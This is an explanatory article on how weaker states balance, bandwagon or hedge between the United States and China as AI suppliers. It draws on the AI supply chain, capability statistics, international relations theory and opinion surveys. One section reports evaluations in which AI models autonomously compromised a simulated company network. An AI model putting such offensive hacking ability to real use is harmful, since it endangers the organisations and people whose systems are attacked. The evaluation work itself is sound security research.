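# Balancing, bandwagoning and hedging by states choosing between rival AI powers

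## What choices does a state have if it is not an AI power?

In international relations theory, balancing, bandwagoning and hedging are three strategies a state can follow when it has to deal with stronger states. Scholars developed the terms to explain armies and alliances. They are now relevant to artificial intelligence because nearly all the firms that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems are American or Chinese, and most other governments must get such systems from one country or the other. In this sense, the United States and China are the two AI powers, and every other state, from Japan to the smallest importer, is weaker in AI, whatever its wealth or military strength.

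### The three strategies

A state balances when it resists a stronger power. *Grand Strategy* (2024), a primer from the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own capabilities, from external balancing, in which it forms alliances. The coalitions that fought Germany in the two world wars are classic examples of external balancing.

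A state bandwagons when it sides with the stronger or more threatening power. The political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik, in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging* (2024), describes bandwagoning as accepting power and balancing as rejecting it. In his account, a weaker state that cannot counter a rising power joins it, either for gain or to have less to fear from it. Several East European governments did so with Nazi Germany in the 1930s. States may also bandwagon without being afraid. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that states balance to keep what they have and usually bandwagon to get something they want, which matters when the stronger side has a useful technology to share.

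A state hedges when it keeps useful ties with both rivals, through commitments that partly offset each other, so that it does not depend on either rival's success or goodwill. Since the 1990s several Southeast Asian governments have traded heavily with China while keeping up military cooperation with the United States. Scholars disagree about how much of this behaviour counts as hedging.

### The AI stack, and how a supplier can withdraw it

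An AI power can offer or withhold many separate things. Advanced AI depends on a supply chain that runs from minerals and energy to chips, then data centres and cloud services, then models, and finally the applications people use. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain more finely, into 14 layers and 137 elements, including helium, chip design and data-centre capacity.

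**Minerals and energy.** China has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. A government can cut off a mineral by requiring export licences and refusing to grant them. Few weaker states make chips, so most would feel this indirectly, through chip supply and prices. Energy is different because a country that hosts data centres can often generate the power itself. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists the advantages such countries can sell, including cheap fossil fuel in the Gulf and, in Canada, Sweden and Finland, a cool climate that lowers a data centre's power needs. Chatham House thinks energy may give these states more leverage than any other input to AI.

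**Chips.** American control is tightest over chips, even though most of the manufacturing happens elsewhere. Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute (the processing power for training and running models), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces.

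Washington uses licences to control who may buy the finished chips, and its foreign direct product rules extend that power to some equipment that other countries make with American technology. In 2025 it imposed a licence requirement on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Scarcity increases Washington's power. The think tank CNAS (2026) found that chip production had become a binding constraint on new AI computing capacity. China cannot yet make up the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute. However, refusing a licence only blocks future deliveries and does not stop a state from using the chips it already has.

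**Data centres and cloud.** A state that cannot buy or house enough chips can rent them over the internet. Chatham House found that most countries depend almost entirely on American providers for cloud computing, despite European attempts to build an alternative. A provider can cut off service simply by closing an account. Chatham House also notes that the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which worries even American allies, lets the authorities compel American firms to hand over data they store abroad.

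The developer of a closed model runs it on servers it chooses and sells access, which it can end immediately. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings reports that Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. An open-weight model is much harder to withdraw because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's continuing permission. Chinese firms offer such models close to the frontier at very low marginal cost. However, the developer can still withhold later versions, and users need chips to run the version they have.

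**Applications.** Software for reading hospital scans or managing a power grid can come from firms in almost any country, but much of it runs on a foreign model in a foreign cloud and stops working if either becomes unavailable. A company may also decide on its own to cut a state off. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that technology firms could deny weaker states data, compute or models in a dispute over taxation or content moderation.

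### How concentrated AI capability is

| Measure | United States | China | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute received since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | United Kingdom: $4.5 billion (2024) | Stanford HAI; Brookings; Chatham House |
| Notable models of 2025, February 2026 count | 50 | 30 | South Korea: 5 | Stanford HAI |
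| Notable models of 2025, later count | 59 | 35 | South Korea: 8 | Brookings |

The compute figures are based on customs records and estimates of domestic production, and the Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, put the American share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%. By number of chips, China has about 18% of the world total, but many are weaker models. Smuggling makes any figure for China uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

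The investment gap between the United States and China is probably narrower than it looks, since the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. For other states, the gap is as wide as it looks. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI, while the European Union's tender for large AI computing centres, which opened in July, offers up to €10 billion of public money.

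The two model counts cover only models that Epoch AI picks by hand as "notable", for technical advances, historical significance or citations. They differ because Epoch AI keeps adding to the list. The United States and China are much closer in model performance than in money or chips. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). A government content with a model slightly behind the best can therefore get one from either country, but for now only the United States can supply advanced chips in bulk.

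AI infrastructure can also be located in one country and owned by a company from another. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of it is abroad. Liu and Turobov record ownership and location separately for 137 elements of the AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine of these elements, but only one has production or operations there. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four have production or operations in Vietnam. Neither ownership nor location proves that a country's government controls an element.

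### Several choices, which need not agree

A government makes several separate choices between the AI powers. It decides whose chips to buy, whose cloud to rent, which models to run, which technical standards to adopt, which diplomatic groups to join and which armed forces to work with. Different ministries may make these decisions years apart. For example, a health ministry in a country that has a defence treaty with the United States could run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips in a local telephone company's data centre.

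Real cases are nearly as mixed. Singapore has research centres run by Google, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei (Atlas Institute, 2025). Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated. Japan relies on Nvidia and American cloud providers but also funds its own Japanese-language models. Chatham House counts that as hedging, although Japan is hardly spreading its risks between the two rivals, since none of the foreign suppliers Chatham House names is Chinese.

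The choices affect one another. Brookings expects that if Japan, South Korea and Europe built up joint AI capacity, Washington could respond with new licence conditions on advanced chips or stricter terms in cloud contracts. A supplier with few competitors at one layer, such as chips, can constrain what a customer does at the others. A state's freedom therefore depends more on having an alternative at the layers with few suppliers than on how many layers it has diversified.

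### Which states, and what each has to bargain with

Some weaker states make things that the AI powers cannot easily replace. The Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC (Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, but Taipei runs its own technology policy). South Korea makes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies materials and production equipment. Cutting off one of these economies would hurt the power that did it. Their hardest decision is often whether to refuse a customer because a rival power demands it. Strength in one layer of the AI supply chain also does not carry over to the rest. South Korea, for example, had no major publicly known cluster of AI chips in operation in mid-2026, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy,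 2026).

The United Arab Emirates has capital, energy and speed. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centres and found that how soon a site can start running matters more than electricity prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American facility more than $500 million over its life. The United States and the UAE ranked highest among countries for that reason. The UAE has used this appeal to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project, and has gained access to advanced models in return. It still depends on American technology, and its advantage could fade. If war in the Middle East caused a delay of a year and a half, the UAE would drop to fourth place.

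A poor importer has much less to trade. Measured by where firms are headquartered, many countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia appear in only one or two layers of the AI supply chain. Such a state can seldom afford its own compute and has little technology to withhold. Hedging may also be beyond its means, because combining American, Chinese and domestic systems takes skilled engineers and careful procurement. Chatham House recommends hedging for countries that can afford this, like Singapore and Japan. A government that can't may have to take whichever offer is cheap enough, and what it can offer in return is mostly outside AI, in minerals, market access or diplomatic support.

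Many states fall between these types. The EU imports a lot of cloud services and AI models, but it also writes rules that large American firms follow, and its public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year. India also falls between the types, with a vast market but far less money per person than the EU.

The two most important questions for all of them are whether AI pushes weaker states towards bandwagoning and whether hedging can last. AI could push states towards bandwagoning because the leader's advantages keep growing or because reliance on its stack turns into political influence. A state might well hedge today, while two suppliers compete for its business, but lose the option later if one falls too far behind to be worth buying from.

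## Do weaker states usually balance against the strongest?

Schweller observed that most scholars expected states to ally against a rising power, while leaders throughout history have expected them to side with it. In 1947, for example, the American official Dean Acheson warned the US cabinet that if Greece came under Russian control, the effects would reach Turkey, Italy, France and the whole of Western Europe. An AI power that bullies its customers will drive them to its rival if the scholars are right, but if the leaders are right, each country that signs up with an AI power will make the next one easier to win.

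### Waltz's case for balancing

The best-known argument that weaker states balance against the strongest comes from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz starts from anarchy, meaning that no authority above states enforces promises or protects the weak, so each state has to look after itself. He argues that states put survival first because they cannot pursue wealth, influence or anything else without it. They use power as a means to survival and do not try to get as much of it as they can. If they did, they would join the stronger side and share its winnings. Waltz instead expects secondary states to "flock to the weaker side; for it is the stronger side that threatens them" (quoted in Schweller).

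Waltz thought that a state would be safer and more appreciated on the weaker side. Suppose two coalitions have 50 and 40 units of strength and an uncommitted state has 10. If the state joins the weaker coalition, the two sides are equal, and its partners need it to stay equal. If it joins the stronger one, its side leads 60 to 40, so its partners hardly need it, and nothing stops them from turning on it once they have won.

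The argument only works if the weaker side has a chance. If the coalitions had 80 and 10 units, adding the third state's 10 to the weaker side would still leave it outmatched four to one. Waltz recognised that weak states often give way to strong ones because opposing them makes no sense.

The theory is also ambiguous. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), points out that Waltz's book can be read as predicting either that most states will balance or only that the system will return to balance, whichever states bring that about. Fiammenghi prefers to judge by outcomes. Many small states sided with France during the Napoleonic Wars, but the choices of Denmark or Saxony made little difference to French security, while Austria, Britain and Russia repeatedly threatened it.

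Waltz could be right about the balance of power even if most weaker states never balance. For example, China's own spending on chips and models might offset American power while every other government bought American ones.

### Joining the stronger side for gain

Waltz assumes that states care most about keeping what they have. Schweller thinks this is true only of satisfied states. Mussolini's Italy, for example, wanted to dominate the Mediterranean, and in 1936 Mussolini expected more help and more freedom from Hitler than from the weaker Anglo-French side. Italy suffered heavily for that choice, but in Schweller's view it lost because it was on the weaker side after the United States entered the war.

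To describe what states want, Schweller compares two quantities. The first, *x*, is the cost a state would bear to gain things it lacks, and the second, *y*, is the cost it would bear to defend what it has. The difference, *x* − *y*, measures its interest in changing the existing order. He names the resulting types after animals:

- Lions are satisfied great powers with a high *y* and a low *x*. They balance, or leave the job to someone else.
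- Lambs will pay little for either purpose. They appease, follow whatever looks like the future, or keep their distance in the hope that the aggressor will eat them last.
- Jackals will pay a lot to defend what they have and even more to gain. They follow a stronger state and take a share.
- Wolves, such as Nazi Germany, want gains so much that they will risk their own survival.

The single number doesn't show how much a weaker state would sacrifice. A lamb with *x* = 2 and *y* = 1 scores the same as a jackal with *x* = 9 and *y* = 8, although only the jackal would make large sacrifices. A poor AI importer and a rich one might likewise be equally dissatisfied but behave differently, because only the rich one can afford to act.

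Schweller also distinguishes several kinds of bandwagoning. "Jackal" bandwagoning means joining an expanding power for a share of the spoils. Hungary, for example, gained parts of Czechoslovakia with German help in 1938 and 1939, joined Hitler's Anti-Comintern Pact and left the League of Nations. "Piling on" means joining the winning side once the winner of a war is clear. Turkey, for example, declared war on Germany and Japan in February 1945 because the Allies would not admit latecomers to the founding conference of the United Nations.

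In "wave of the future" bandwagoning, states join the stronger side because they think it represents the future. Many poorer countries saw communism this way during the Cold War. After Germany's victories of 1940, the Japanese expressed the feeling with the catchphrase "Don't miss the bus." Schweller's last type is the domino effect, in which an outside event sets off a chain reaction among closely linked countries. In his example, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon reportedly sought similar arrangements after Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization reached an accord in 1993.

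"Wave of the future" bandwagoning seems the closest match for AI, since a government can adopt a power's technology even if it has no enemy to fear or territory to gain. Schweller thought that the Soviet satellite Sputnik won over more countries than Soviet military pressure ever could, though he gave no figures. If governments join an AI coalition late to gain a say in its rules, that might be a counterpart to "piling on".

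Schweller believes that bandwagoning is more common than Waltz suggests, partly because balancing means paying for armies and perhaps fighting, whereas a bandwagoner usually expects to gain. However, his evidence consists of examples, mostly from European wars since 1494, which cannot establish which behaviour is more common. Some of these cases also ended in balancing. Russia joined Napoleon in 1807 for the promise of territory, but by February 1814 it was fighting him, and it and its allies had twice as many troops as France. Schweller blames Napoleon for driving his allies together by attacking them. That fits Waltz's warning about what a strong partner may do, but it also suggests that a leading state that keeps rewarding its followers could retain them for a long time.

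### When one state is too far ahead

After the Soviet Union collapsed, no coalition of great powers formed against the United States, which puzzled many scholars. Brooks and Wohlforth (2008), in *World Out of Balance*, argue that existing theories were a poor guide because they came from periods with two or more great powers. In their view, once one state's share of power passes a certain threshold, the international system generally stops constraining its security policy. They examined four possible constraints on the United States: a balancing coalition, economic interdependence, the need for a good reputation in international institutions, and the need for legitimacy. They concluded that none constrained it strongly. They had dismissed balancing in 2002 but had expected the other three to be powerful.

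Fiammenghi combines this claim with Waltz's in a curve that relates a state's relative power to its security, meaning its probability of survival. At first, growing power makes a state safer, because it becomes a more useful ally and its opponents cannot easily organise. Later, its allies begin to worry more about being controlled by it than about their common enemies. Some leave, neutral states join the other side, and each further gain in power makes the state less safe. If it becomes so strong that no coalition could defeat it, its opponents give up and bandwagon, and its security rises again. Fiammenghi thinks Macedonia and Rome were this strong relative to the Greek city-states.

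The curve explains how balancing and bandwagoning can both occur, at different levels of power. But it is hard to test without an independent measure of the threshold, because one can always say that the leader is below the threshold when states balance and has reached it when they don't. Fiammenghi makes much the same complaint about realism, the school to which all these theories belong, since both balancing and lasting hegemony confirm some version of it.

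China's later rise also challenges Brooks and Wohlforth's expectation that American primacy would last. China has built up its own forces and technology, which looks like internal balancing by a state too large to need a coalition. Weaker states cannot do this, so the threshold could still apply to them. Americans still disagree about the policy implications. Defense Priorities describes a split between "primacists", who think global hegemony is stable, and "restrainers", who think pursuing it overextends the United States and provokes others to balance.

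### Waiting, and the effect of combining forces

A government can also wait to see who wins. In the political scientist Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), a mathematical model of alignment lets a state wait, balance or bandwagon. Its choice depends partly on the returns to scale when allies combine their forces. With constant returns, allies with 3 and 2 units of strength have a combined strength of 5. With increasing returns, their combined strength is more than 5, perhaps because one has ships and the other has soldiers.

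A simplified example (not Powell's own) shows why this matters. State A has 5 units of strength, B has 3 and C has 2. A and B are about to fight over a prize. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, and the loser drops out.

If C waits, A wins with probability 5/8 and B with probability 3/8. C then splits the prize with the winner in proportion to their strength, getting 2/7 if A won or 2/5 if B won. Its expected share is 5/8 × 2/7 + 3/8 × 2/5, or about 33%.

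If C bandwagons with A, the two win with probability 7/10 and C receives 2/7 of the prize, for an expected share of 20%. If C balances with B, the two win with probability 5/10 and C receives 2/5 of the prize, so its expected share is again 20%. Joining the stronger partner raises C's chance of winning but reduces its share of the prize in the same proportion.

Suppose an alliance multiplies its members' combined strength by *s*. C's expected share becomes 2*s*/(7*s* + 3) if it bandwagons and 2*s*/(5*s* + 5) if it balances. The table compares constant returns (*s* = 1) with an alliance that doubles its members' strength (*s* = 2). It also includes a case in which allies keep a promise to split the prize equally.

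| C's choice | Split by strength, *s* = 1 | Split by strength, *s* = 2 | Equal split, *s* = 1 | Equal split, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Balance with B | 20% | 27% | 25% | 33% |
| Bandwagon with A | 20% | 24% | 35% | 41% |

Higher returns to scale make both alliances more attractive relative to waiting, but they do not determine which one C should choose. If allies split the prize according to strength, B is the better partner whenever *s* is above 1, but waiting is better than either alliance until *s* reaches about 4.6. If A can credibly promise half the prize, C should bandwagon with A.

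C might doubt that A would keep such a promise after winning, but doubt does not always prevent an alliance. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three factions that share power in an authoritarian government. In the model, two factions may combine against the third even when both foresee that they will turn on each other afterwards. In other cases, two factions fight while the third stays out. The model is about domestic politics, but a weaker state could reason in the same way about a powerful ally.

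For AI, a high *s* would mean that partners who pool their chips, data and engineers can build something none of them could build alone. The prize would include access to the result, and the leader may be able to change the terms later. Waiting also does more harm than in the example, since a government has to do without the technology until it chooses a supplier.

### The historical record

Waltz wrote that hegemony leads to balance and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests claims of this kind with case studies from well beyond modern Europe, including Rome, India, China, the Americas and East Asia. Fiammenghi cites the book for examples of systems in which balancing failed altogether. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals and unified the country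 in 221 BC.

Such cases are evidence against the idea that a balance always returns. They are less informative about what weaker states tried to do, because a coalition can form too late, or form in time and still lose.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied how great powers formed alliances over the last five centuries. They analyzed the European system, in which land armies mattered most, separately from the global maritime system. Great powers often formed coalitions against the leader in Europe, but did so much less often in the maritime system. When power at sea was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. Great powers also formed more and larger alliances with the leading sea power than against it.

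Their explanation, which the blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) quotes, is that land powers and sea powers pose different threats. A large army can cross a border, seize territory and overthrow a government. A leading sea power has a smaller army and mostly wants access to markets. Other states may resent its terms of trade, but far less than they would resent an invasion. The leading sea power also tends to be the leading economy and often provides public goods, so other great powers have reasons to join it. They may want its support against a land power or another rival, a place in its economic system, or a share of the spoils if it wins a war.

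If states join the sea power because they fear someone's army, the result is harder to interpret, because they are bandwagoning with the strongest state in the world and balancing against the strongest one nearby. Selden's *Alignment, Alliance, and American Grand Strategy* describes how American foreign policy was widely unpopular in the early 2000s, yet many governments, above all those of Russia's and China's neighbours, worked more closely with Washington on defence. They joined its military exercises and operations, negotiated over bases or sought to enter a US-led alliance. Some of a sea power's support may therefore come from fear of a land power, and could disappear if that threat faded.

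Levy and Thompson's account also competes with Brooks and Wohlforth's. Either could explain why nobody formed a coalition against the United States after the Cold War, so that case isn't evidence for one over the other. Evidence from earlier centuries supports Levy and Thompson's account. The Dutch in the seventeenth century and the British in the eighteenth and nineteenth did not have America's overall lead, but balancing against leading sea powers was still comparatively rare.

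The best evidence for balancing thus comes from great powers that faced a large army on their own continent. A small state choosing a cloud provider is in a very different position, and Levy and Thompson did not study small states. Their distinction between land and sea powers is still useful because it draws attention to the kind of harm a leading power can do.

### Is an AI power more like an army or a navy?

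Economically, an AI power looks more like a navy. *Sea Power*, a paper on the website of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, uses a formal model and data on more than two dozen navies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It attributes the high concentration of sea power to large fixed costs and high capital requirements. Frontier AI has both features. The paper also finds that sea power moved in cycles, with periods of intense arms competition, so concentration did not guarantee that one country would stay ahead.

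The threat from a leading AI power also resembles the threat from a leading sea power in some ways. A country that loses access to American chips or models suffers, but nobody occupies its territory. Levy and Thompson note that leading sea powers create international regimes to protect their position, and Pax Silica could serve a similar purpose for AI.

The comparison between AI suppliers and sea powers has limits, however. Levy and Thompson expect little balancing against sea powers because sea powers seldom threaten another state's territory or constitution. The supplier of a foreign AI model could disrupt a country's hospitals or power grid without sending in troops. If suppliers could also manipulate the country's politics or disable its government, Levy and Thompson's reason would not apply to them.

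The two AI powers also have large armed forces, which AI may strengthen. A country that shares a land border with China has to consider the Chinese army when it decides whether to accept a Chinese firm's model. AI might even give one power a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all other states. That power would be more dangerous than any land power in history. Other states would have the strongest reason to balance just before that point, when they might not yet recognise the danger. After it, they would be on the last part of Fiammenghi's curve, where resistance cannot succeed.

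For now, the AI powers are mainly suppliers to most weaker states far from China, so the naval comparison fits these states better. Broad coalitions against the leader are therefore unlikely, though individual governments may still look for a second supplier.

### What each theory predicts

None of these scholars was writing about AI, so the predictions below extend their arguments to it.

| Theory | If the two AI powers are close | If one is far ahead |
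|---|---|---|
| Waltz | Weaker states lean towards whichever power is behind | They support the second power as long as it has a chance |
| Schweller | Satisfied states side with the defender of the existing order; dissatisfied ones look for gains | More states join the leader, for rewards or because it looks like the future |
| Brooks and Wohlforth | Balancing can still constrain both powers | Balancing largely stops |
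| Fiammenghi | A rising power gains partners until they start to fear its control | Balancing increases, then turns into bandwagoning when resistance is hopeless |
| Levy and Thompson, if AI resembles sea power | Coalitions against the leader are uncommon | They become rarer, and more states ally with the leader |
| Levy and Thompson, if AI resembles land power | States watch the stronger power and sometimes combine against it | They form coalitions against it more often |

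The United States and China are close in AI models, but the United States is far ahead in chips. A government might reasonably treat models as an open contest and chips as one that the United States has already won, at least for several years.

If the American lead in chips keeps growing, governments' reactions could help test these theories against each other. Waltz's argument implies that weaker states should put more effort into Chinese or domestic chips as the gap widens, until the effort looks hopeless. Brooks and Wohlforth's argument implies that such efforts should fade. Schweller's implies that much would depend on what Washington offered, because a generous leader would attract more followers than an equally strong but stingy one.

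Buying American chips would be poor evidence of bandwagoning on its own, because a government may have no other supplier with enough to sell. Bandwagoning would be easier to recognise if the government also gave up a workable Chinese alternative or began to support American positions it had opposed.

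## Which AI power do weaker states have more reason to fear?

The American political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states ally against the power that threatens them most, which need not be the strongest. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies were considerably stronger than the Soviet Union and its allies. If states joined the weaker side, as Waltz expected, many of America's partners should have switched to the Soviet side, but few did. On Walt's account, Western Europe had more to fear from the Soviet Union, whose army was nearby, than from the United States, which was an ocean away.

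Applied to AI, balance-of-threat theory suggests that a government should care less about which power has the most chips than about which one could harm it and might want to.

### Walt's four sources of threat

Walt names four things that make a state threatening:

- **Aggregate power** is the state's total resources, including its population, industry, armed forces and technology.
- **Proximity** matters because using force is easier close to home.
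- **Offensive capability** is the ability to threaten another state's territory or sovereignty at an acceptable cost.
- **Perceived intentions** are what other governments believe the state wants to do with its power.

Like Waltz, Walt thinks a threatened state is usually safer if it resists. In a 1985 article, he warned that joining the dominant power "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence" (quoted in the reading notes *Walt* (2008)).

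Walt tested his theory on 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. Governments in the region mostly allied against their neighbours and sought weapons and money from Moscow or Washington to use against each other. Many of them feared Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser, partly because his broadcasts and popularity could turn other Arab rulers' own people against them.

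This evidence comes from one region in one period, when the two superpowers were competing to arm it, so a government that fell out with one could usually turn to the other. States that import AI can similarly switch between suppliers of models, but not yet between suppliers of advanced chips.

Walt also expected exceptions. According to *Stephen M. Walt. 1987. The Origins of Alliances* (2010), a set of notes on the book's second chapter, states are more likely to balance if they are strong or can expect help from allies. According to Wikisum's *The Origins of Alliances*, a student summary, they are more likely to bandwagon if they hope to appease the threatening power, have no available allies, or a war is already under way.

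Many AI importers meet some of these conditions. A poor country adds little to any coalition and could suffer badly if it angered its only supplier of advanced chips. So Walt's theory allows for a lot of bandwagoning among the weakest importers, although he is best known for predicting balancing.

A state that bandwagons needs some assurance that its stronger partner won't turn against it. According to Wikisum, members of a balancing alliance need less assurance because each joins to defend itself. An AI supplier could make its promise not to turn against a customer more believable by delivering things it cannot easily take back, such as chips located in the customer's country or an open-weight model.

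### Power, distance and control of a country's systems

Measured by aggregate power in AI, weaker states have more reason to fear the United States because it has a large lead in computing power. But a state with more resources can also offer its allies more, and in Walt's Cold War case the stronger side attracted more allies.

Proximity gives many Asian states more reason to fear China, which has land borders with 14 countries and maritime disputes with several others. For Canada and Mexico, the nearby power is the United States. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that people in both countries now view China more favourably than the United States.

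However, living near a power does not always make people fear it. Pakistan borders China, and 90% of Pakistanis view China favourably, the highest share in the survey. Pakistan's main enemy is India, and China is its most important partner against India. This is similar to the Middle East that Walt studied, where governments used a superpower against a neighbour.

Distance matters less for a company that runs another country's hospital software or government cloud, since it can cut off service from anywhere. Control over a country's systems could therefore count as a second kind of proximity, although Walt did not describe it that way.

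Comparing an AI supplier to a powerful neighbour is flawed, partly because a country can often choose its suppliers but not its neighbours. Governments that already fear a power will tend to avoid its systems, so the states most dependent on a supplier may be the ones that feared it least to begin with. A supplier can also do fewer kinds of harm by controlling those systems than a neighbour can with an army across the border.

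Dependence on American cloud providers also explains little about which countries fear which power. Most countries share it, so it cannot account for the large differences between, say, the Philippines and Indonesia. Walt also concluded that political penetration, such as the use of foreign agents and advisers inside a country, was not by itself a strong cause of alignment. That finding may not apply to cloud providers, though, because cutting them off could shut down hospitals, while a government could expel Soviet advisers without that risk.

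A better test would compare opinion before and after a supplier used its control. The suspension of two American models in June 2026 might have allowed that comparison, but interviews for the two large surveys discussed below ended before it happened. For now, it seems simpler to count control of a country's systems as an offensive capability and to use "proximity" only for geography.

### What AI adds to offensive capability

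A power might also use AI to break into systems it does not supply. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, provides the best evidence so far of how well AI can do this. The institute built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Two models from the American developer OpenAI compromised it in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

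GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

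The institute has published no Zero Energy result for a Chinese model. The closest comparison is its earlier study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025, the gap for open-weight models was six to ten months.

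The Chinese models were still well short of Astra. In a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 steps. If the four-to-seven-month gap held, a Chinese open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra in the first half of 2027. The institute cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

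These tests measure what companies' models can do, but both governments also have professional hackers and may have access to unreleased models. Still, the results suggest that the United States is ahead in automated hacking and that its lead could be short. A government choosing a system to use for ten years should probably assume that both powers will be able to attack it.

In Walt's theory, a power's offensive capability gives other states a reason to balance against it. AI hacking complicates this because the models that can find weaknesses for attackers can also find them for defenders to fix. A state that refused American models out of fear of American hacking might be less able to defend itself against either power, so fear of attack could push it towards the leading AI power.

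### How each power has treated its partners

Both powers have used trade to punish other states. In 2010, Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a fishing captain near contested islands. China restricted group tours to South Korea in 2017 after Seoul agreed to host an American missile-defence system. In 2020 it put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19.

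In 2025 the Trump administration imposed tariffs on most of America's trading partners, including allies such as Japan and South Korea. It raised duties on many Brazilian goods to 50%, citing the prosecution of former Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro. Many Indian goods faced the same rate, partly because India was buying Russian oil.

The Chinese measures usually followed a particular political act, so a government could often tell what to avoid. This helps the Philippines and Japan little, because they could end their disputes with China only by giving up territory or waters they claim. The American tariffs hit friends and rivals alike, which made them harder to avoid, but Washington was often willing to bargain. Japan got a lower rate after promising $550 billion of investment in the United States. In Walt's terms, this looks like appeasement, which makes sense when the stronger state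 seems open to a deal.

It is hard to say from this record which power is more likely to coerce a customer over AI. A country with a territorial dispute with China has good reason to worry more about Beijing, while one without such a dispute may reasonably find Washington less predictable.

### What recent surveys found

Schulman and colleagues surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026. In the 20 countries that Pew had surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% in 2023 to 36% in 2026, while the share with a favourable view of China rose from 32% to 46%. In *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?*, Huang sees this as more of an American decline than a Chinese surge. The American fall of 22 points was larger, but China's 14-point gain was also substantial.

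People in 25 of the 36 countries surveyed now view China more favourably than the United States, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026). People in only six view the United States more favourably: Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland. Across all 36 countries, a median of 23% have confidence in Donald Trump's handling of world affairs, according to Pew's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026).

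People can view a power favourably and still fear it. Pew came closer to measuring perceived intentions when it asked people in 17 middle-income countries how much the United States and China interfere in other countries' affairs. A median of 75% said the United States interferes a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 45% for China.

The most direct evidence on choosing sides comes from Southeast Asia. *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026), produced for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, reports an online survey of 2,008 people conducted in January and February 2026. Respondents worked in research, business, government, international organisations, civil society and the media. The researchers sought out informed people rather than sampling at random, so the results do not represent the general public.

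In 2026, survey respondents were asked which power ASEAN, Southeast Asia's 11-member association, should choose if it were "forced to align itself with one of the strategic rivals". China received 52.0% and the United States 48.0%, with every country given equal weight. In 2025 the United States had led by 52.3% to 47.7%. The 2026 survey included Timor-Leste for the first time, but China would still have led with 51.4% without it.

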